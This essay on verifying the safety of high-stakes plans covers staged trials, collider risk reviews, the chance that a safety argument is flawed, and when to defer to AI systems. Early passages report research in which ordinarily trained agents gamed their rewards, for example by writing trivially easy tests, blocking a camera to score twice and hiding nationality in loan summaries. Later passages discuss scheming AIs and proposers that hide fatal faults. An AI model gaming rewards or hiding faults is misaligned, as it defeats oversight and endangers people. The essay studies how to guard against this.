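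In the second task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so easy that poor code passed them. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests it never saw. In the third task, a simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box so it could push both boxes in and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

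The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each case and based the approval on the copy's decision. The agent again learned to hide the nationality, this time in the tone of its summary. MONA also cannot prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect.

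An agent trained with MONA also gives up good strategies that nobody would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, so they did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, whose mistakes could do only limited damage.

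MONA makes most sense when an undetected failure would be intolerable and people can judge individual steps well. Results better than the approved strategy should allow are a warning sign. For example, if a loan model that uses only cash flow should be right about 70 percent of the time, one that is right much more often must be using something else.

MONA helps with the accelerator only if the verifier can influence the proposer's training before it produces the design. Otherwise, the verifier could still apply the same principle by approving the construction one step at a time, as long as engineers can see what each step is for. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that each step must be safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm, and switching on the finished machine at full power may be too large a step.

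### Small stages with measurement between them

If full power is too large a step, the verifier can approach it gradually and measure what happens. Zhou and colleagues' system for controlling batteries checks each action by calculating its effect. A staged trial can be used when nobody can do that calculation:

1. The verifier finds a limit on the harm the first stage could do that doesn't depend on understanding the plan.
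2. The proposer commits to predictions of what the instruments will show, and the verifier decides in advance which readings would stop the trial.
3. The operators run the stage, return the machine to its starting state, and wait for any delayed effects.
4. The verifier allows a larger stage only if the predictions were accurate and it can again limit the possible harm.

Suppose the first stage uses ten of the accelerator's 40 conditions, with the magnets at half current. At this stage, the machine can hold or draw at most 50 megajoules. The helium tank can absorb 100 megajoules, so heat cannot burst it, even if the heat comes from an unforeseen process. The proposer's model predicts at most 20 megajoules of heat, but a magnet quenches during the stage and the instruments record 27.5 megajoules.

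The extra 7.5 megajoules shows that the model is missing something. A magnet's stored energy grows with the square of its current, so a quench at full current would release four times as much, or 30 megajoules. Without simulating any of the trillion cases, the verifier has found that the total with all 40 conditions on could reach 110 megajoules and burst the tank.

This works when the harm from each stage is small and reversible, any danger shows up in the measurements before the next stage begins, and results at one stage are a good guide to the next. It then has a great advantage over a proof or an estimate, because the real machine is subject to physics that the model leaves out. If the predictions get less accurate with each stage, the method is starting to fail, even if every reading is still within its limit.

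Like spot checks, test runs can easily miss rare faults. If a magnet quenches once in a thousand runs, there is a 97 percent chance that it won't quench in 30 runs.

The verifier also has to measure the right thing. In a chain reaction where each event triggers *k* others on average, one initial event leads to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

events if *k* is below 1. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, there is no limit. Someone watching only for damage might see none until it is too late, but someone measuring *k* can see the threshold coming.

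Some dangers appear without warning once a threshold is crossed. A collision can create a particle of mass *m* only if at least *mc*² of energy is available, so trials at up to 90 percent of full energy reveal nothing about a particle that needs 95 percent. Control software could also behave well at every setting below the maximum but fail at the maximum, either by accident or because a dishonest proposer wrote it that way.

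Other plans have no small or reversible version. Releasing a few organisms that can reproduce may have the same eventual effect as releasing many, and switching off an AI achieves little if it has already copied itself elsewhere. Waiting between stages doesn't help if the harm takes longer to appear than the wait. A coolant that takes ten years to reach the groundwater would pass a series of trials held a year apart.

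In such cases the first full trial may be the disaster. The verifier can stop at the last stage whose harm it can limit. An accelerator running at 90 percent of its full energy, for example, might still be very useful. To go further, the verifier has to approve a step that no earlier trial has tested.

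## Putting a number on the remaining risk and deciding

Physicists took an untested step of this kind in July 1945, when they exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test. Three years earlier, Edward Teller had warned that the heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the air would not get hot or dense enough. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so he could not show that ignition was impossible.

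Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946, after the test. Instead of simulating the fireball, they compared two rates at each temperature *T*:

$$\text{safety factor}(T) = \frac{\text{energy the hot air loses per second}}{\text{energy fusion produces per second}}.$$

If this ratio is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out however the fireball develops. They found that it was, even assuming that nuclei fuse about as easily as their size allows. In the 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge measured the real fusion rate and found that it was lower than assumed.

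The 1946 argument was a pessimistic bound on a narrow claim, and it has held up well. But the physicists admitted that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they gave no probability for this. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes a later figure, from a 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that would give such a figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that the figure was far too large and that Compton had probably made it up.

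### Letting nature run the experiment

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek, replying to these fears, added almost as an afterthought that the machine might produce strangelets. These are hypothetical clumps of matter containing strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, one after another, until it had consumed the Earth.

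At Brookhaven's request, Busza and colleagues (1999) wrote *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, in which they concluded that established physical laws firmly excluded a disaster. They also used evidence that did not require simulating a strangelet. Cosmic rays, which include fast, heavy nuclei, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, they should have destroyed the Moon by now.

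Suppose the Moon has undergone *N* collisions comparable to RHIC's, each with a chance *q* of starting a disaster. Then

$$P(\text{Moon survives}) \approx e^{-qN}, \qquad P(\text{disaster at RHIC}) \approx qn,$$

where *n* is the number of collisions planned at RHIC, about 2 × 10¹¹ over ten years. If *q* were 1/*N*, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. Its survival therefore cannot rule out a risk of *n*/*N* at RHIC. On the most cautious assumptions for which Busza and colleagues gave a limit, this came to one in 100,000. To exclude larger risks with 95 percent confidence, the limit has to be three times higher.

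The first version of Busza and colleagues' paper gave a limit of about one in 10,000, which they called a comfortable margin of error. Kent suspects that they confused two questions. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is extremely small. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about *e*⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival would be unsurprising.

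Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used evidence from stars instead. Strangelets made by collisions in space should eventually end up in new stars and make them explode, so the observed number of supernovae limits how many of these strangelets there can be. They put the risk over RHIC's ten years below two in 100 million, and added that the machine would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent objected that this does not follow, because fifty million ten-year runs at that limit would be expected to produce one disaster. For a single run, multiplying the limit by the six billion people then alive gives up to 120 expected deaths, and nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill that many people.

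The comparison with nature also had gaps. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, took the role of devil's advocate and found several:

- The Moon's surface contains plenty of iron but very little gold. If only collisions between very heavy nuclei make strangelets, the Moon's survival gives no useful limit.
- A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it could do harm. One made in a head-on collision at RHIC could be nearly at rest.
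- A strangelet that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth from inside a laboratory, but would almost never survive long enough in space to reach a star.

The cosmic-ray argument replaces a simulation with an observation, but it still needs theory to show that the natural event and the planned one are alike. After Kent criticised their paper, Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the limits on the risk and relied on their theoretical arguments. Kent understood that the American government had authorised RHIC partly based on the paper's first version, and knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again.

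Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to them even if most planets like it had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets form, and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

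The reviews of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) were more careful. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) again compared the machine's collisions with those of cosmic rays, many of which hit the Earth and stars with more energy. A companion analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons why black holes made at the LHC would not be a danger. Several theories predict that microscopic black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays long ago. If they are stable and neutral, any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

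Both colliders have since run without disaster. That is reassuring about strangelets but is weak evidence about the quality of the reviews, since a machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would probably have run safely too.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report concludes that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this figure is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The verifier needs the whole probability:

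$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}).$$

If one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a flawed one leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, then

$$P(\text{disaster}) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering that figure to one in a trillion would barely change the risk.

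A flaw rate of one in a thousand is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The supernova argument for RHIC has about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the chance of an error in the LHC's safety assessment could be as high as one in 100 or even one in 10.

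It helps to ask what kind of flaw is likely. Ord and colleagues separate mistakes in the theory, in the model and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was far too low because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating, which was a failure of theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the physics but left out reactions involving one type of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. If the three parts are sound with probabilities *P(T)*, *P(M | T)* and *P(C)*, the argument is sound with probability

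$$P(\text{sound}) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

Suppose the theory has a one-in-10,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. The argument then has about a 21-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. A machine-checked proof can nearly eliminate mistakes in the calculation, but this only lowers the chance to about 11 in 10,000.

The chance of disaster when the argument is flawed is harder to judge. Most flawed safety reports are about things that turn out to be safe. But Ord and colleagues set aside deliberate fraud, and a verifier of a dangerous plan has to consider it. A flaw inserted by a dishonest proposer is more likely to conceal a real danger than an honest mistake is. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one half instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in the example rises from one in a million to one in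 2,000.

Ord and colleagues argue that the verifier should raise its risk estimate even if this reasoning is probably wrong. If there were a 90 percent chance that the verifier should take the report at face value, the remaining 10 percent would still raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

### Two arguments with the same mistake

A second argument for safety can reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose it has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and its flaws are unrelated to those in the first. Both then fail together only once in a million times, and the total risk falls to

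$$10^{-9} + 10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 2 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Now suppose that one time in 10,000 both arguments share a flaw, such as a model that leaves out quenching. Each is still flawed once in a thousand times overall, so each has a separate flaw about nine times in 10,000. The chance that both fail is

$$10^{-4} + (9 \times 10^{-4})^2 \approx 1.008 \times 10^{-4},$$

and the total risk is about one in 10 million. That is 50 times higher than with independent arguments, and further arguments with the same weakness barely help.

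| Number of arguments | Risk if their flaws are independent | Risk if they share a one-in-10,000 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 in a billion | 1,000 in a billion |
| 2 | 2 in a billion | 102 in a billion |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 101 in a billion |

A verifier should choose checks that depend on different assumptions. A proof and an interactive proof about the same model both fail if the model is wrong, and two copies of one AI share blind spots. Even the cosmic-ray argument is not fully independent of the theoretical one, because physicists who misunderstand strangelets may also misjudge what strangelets would do to a star. A small test of the real machine has its own weaknesses, but it does not rely on the proposer's equations.

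### When to take the proposer's word

The proposer has run a sweep that the verifier can't repeat, so its estimate of the risk may be the best available. Philosophers have worked out when it is rational to use someone else's estimates. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. The decision would still use your values.

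Simply copying the expert's probabilities doesn't work if the expert might be unsure of being the best judge. On learning that a certain person is the expert, you would be sure of it, yet copying that person's doubts would leave you unsure. A popular repair asks what the expert would think after learning the same fact. But it is too weak, because it lets you defer to someone who always gives 80 percent to the wrong one of two possibilities. Dorst and colleagues prove that their condition is equivalent to one they call *total trust*. For every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

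$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{you}}\big[\,X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[X] \ge t\,\big] \ge t.$$

That is, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, your own estimate becomes at least *t* too. The same must hold with "at most" in place of "at least".

Trust can be limited to one subject. The online essay *local trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whom you trust about rain. You initially think there is a 40 percent chance of rain. If she says exactly 75 percent, you move to 70 percent, because you know she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still rather bet using her forecasts than your original 40 percent, but you do best by combining her forecast with what you know about her. A verifier can use a proposer's estimate in the same way.

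To have total trust in the proposer's report that the accelerator's risk is at most one in a billion, the verifier must expect at most one disaster in every billion cases where it would hear such a report. No track record can establish that, because it would have to include about three billion safe machines.

An interest in the outcome makes matters much worse. The theory is about the expert's real probabilities, but the verifier hears only what the proposer chooses to report. Suppose that one design in a hundred is disastrous. Nine proposers in ten discover this and report it honestly, and the tenth reports "one in a billion" whatever it finds. After hearing "one in a billion", the verifier should think

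$$P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.1} \approx 0.001.$$

The risk is a million times higher than the proposer reported, and an even lower reported number would not change it. But the verifier has good reason to believe a report that goes against the proposer's interest, as when a proposer that wants approval admits that the tank might burst.

An honest proposer can also be biased. Ord and colleagues note that people who want to show that an experiment is safe, or that it is dangerous, tend to build models that support that answer. If the proposer makes the decision as well as supplying the probabilities, its values matter too. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, by Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, shows that leaving every decision to an AI is rational only if its values almost exactly match yours. Leaving it one kind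 of decision can make sense despite a moderate mismatch, if it knows enough more than you do. But in the medical example in Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), telling an AI more about patients increases the good it does if it is aligned and the harm it does if it is misaligned.

### Deferring to AI on work that is hard to check

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that people will soon have to defer to AI systems anyway, because refusing will become increasingly uncompetitive. People would then rely on AIs for safety research and strategy, where nobody can easily tell good work from bad. The essay sets two main conditions for deferring: the AIs must not be scheming against people, and they must be well-intentioned and competent at work for which they get little or no feedback. It recommends deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than the task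 requires, because less capable AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee.

The author mainly hopes that such AIs need only be good enough to improve the next generation's judgement and values along with its abilities, so that mistakes shrink over time. He or she is fairly confident that something like this is possible, and guesses that well-chosen AIs with about a month's lead over outside dangers would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks. But the author also warns that deferring in a hurry "poses huge risks".

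Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Abram Demski's research programme, described in MATS's *Abram Demski*, addresses the more basic question of when one reasoner with limited abilities should come to trust another.

These proposals do not solve the verifier's problem, because the verifier does not know whether their conditions hold. Redwood Research mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming and with AIs that behave differently in tests. Gradual improvement from one generation to the next also requires that early mistakes be survivable, and approving a disastrous accelerator would not be. The essay's idea of deferring on some tasks but not others is more useful. A verifier might let an AI with no stake in the project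 calculate the energy stored in a magnet, after testing the AI on magnets that people have measured, but make the final decision itself.

### Combining the checks

Each check has two error rates. Let *eᵢ* be the chance that a dangerous plan passes check *i*, and *cᵢ* the chance that a safe one does. If the checks fail independently, then after the plan has passed them all,

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})} = \frac{P_0(\text{dangerous})}{P_0(\text{safe})} \times \frac{e_1}{c_1} \times \frac{e_2}{c_2} \times \cdots,$$

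where *P*₀ is the verifier's probability beforehand. A protocol's soundness error is *e*, so it is not the chance that an approved plan is dangerous. If the plan starts with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, a check that never rejects a safe plan and passes one dangerous plan in three reduces this to 3.6 percent. A debate with a human judge does much less. If judges are right 57.6 percent of the time about safe and dangerous plans alike, as they were in Carro and colleagues' experiment overall, a verdict of "safe" reduces 10 percent only to 7.6.

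A proposer that designs its plan to pass a particular check can push *e* close to 1. It can also keep submitting plans until one passes, so the verifier should count every resubmission.

A sensible order starts with whatever could make the later checks unnecessary:

1. Agree on the stakes and the acceptable risk before reading the safety case. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in this.
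2. Separate the claims that make up "safe", and find out which ones anybody can state exactly.
3. Ask for the smallest version of the plan that is still useful, and look for a limit on its harm that does not depend on the proposer's account.
4. Settle claims about the model with a proof or an interactive proof.
5. Look for ways in which the model could differ from the world. Use critics, questions to the proposer, examination of its internal state, and any natural event that resembles the plan.
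6. List the ways in which the safety case could still be wrong, and estimate each one's contribution to the risk.
7. Add up the contributions, using pessimistic figures, and compare the total with the limit from step 1.

### A rule for refusing

Let *p* be the total probability of disaster, *L* the number of people it would kill, *B* the number of lives the plan would save compared with the best alternative, and *ℓ* the largest number of expected deaths the verifier agreed to accept. The verifier should refuse if

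$$pL > \ell \quad \text{or} \quad pL \ge B.$$

A verifier who knows only an upper limit on *p* should use that limit. Kent's test is whether you would go ahead if you knew the risk equalled that limit.

Standards for how small the risk should be differ by as much as a factor of ten trillion. Some physicists and administrators considered accepting any risk below that of a giant asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He showed that matching British rules for radioactive waste would require a risk of human extinction well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. Kent accepted that the benefits of an experiment might justify a non-negligible risk, but only if its supporters say openly that this is their argument.

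Critics worry that such rules would forbid everything, since anyone can imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection but treats it as irrelevant to AI, where experts' probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues answer it more generally. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but with no known mechanism, holding on to it might too, and the two possibilities cancel out. A machine that creates conditions nobody has studied is different, because only running it exposes people to unknown physics.

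Now suppose that the worst accident at the accelerator would kill a million people, that the machine's discoveries would save 100 lives, and that the verifier will accept at most one expected death. These are its estimates after all the checks short of a trial:

| How the safety case could be wrong | Chance of this | Chance of disaster if so | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interactive proof missed a bad case in the model | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
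| The formula does not express what the verifier meant | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| The software takes the machine outside the modelled cases | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| The model leaves out an important process | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100 in a million |
| The proposer has hidden a fatal fault | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 500 in a million |

The total is about 600 in a million, or 600 expected deaths, so the verifier must refuse. The figures are invented, but the decision does not depend on their precision, because the risk would have to be 600 times smaller to meet the limit. A better proof about the model would not help, since that row is already negligible. To bring the last row alone down to one in a million, the verifier would need about 21 favourable verdicts from debates like those in Carro and colleagues' experiment. This assumes that the debates fail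 independently and that the proposer did not design the fault to survive them.

If the machine would save 10,000 lives instead of 100, its expected benefit would exceed its expected harm, but the verifier would still refuse because of the limit it had set. Someone who cares only about the expected number of lives would call this a mistake, but the limit protects the verifier from a proposer that exaggerates the benefits, which are often as hard to check as the risks.

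The verifier can instead consider the small first stage, with ten conditions and half the magnet current. Suppose it can show that an accident at this stage would kill at most the ten people on site, and that this argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If the risk of an accident is still 600 in a million, the expected number of deaths is

$$0.0006 \times (10 + 0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000) \approx 0.6.$$

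This is within the limit, so the verifier can approve the first stage if the expected benefit is greater than 0.6 lives. If the limit applies to the whole project, later stages together can add at most 0.4 expected deaths.

Nearly all of the 0.6 expected deaths come from the chance that the argument for the limit on harm is wrong. The calculation assumes that this chance is no higher when the machine has a hidden danger. If the same unknown physics could both cause the accident and spread its harm beyond the site, the argument might fail one time in ten instead of one in a thousand. The expected number of deaths would then be about 60, and the verifier should refuse the first stage too.
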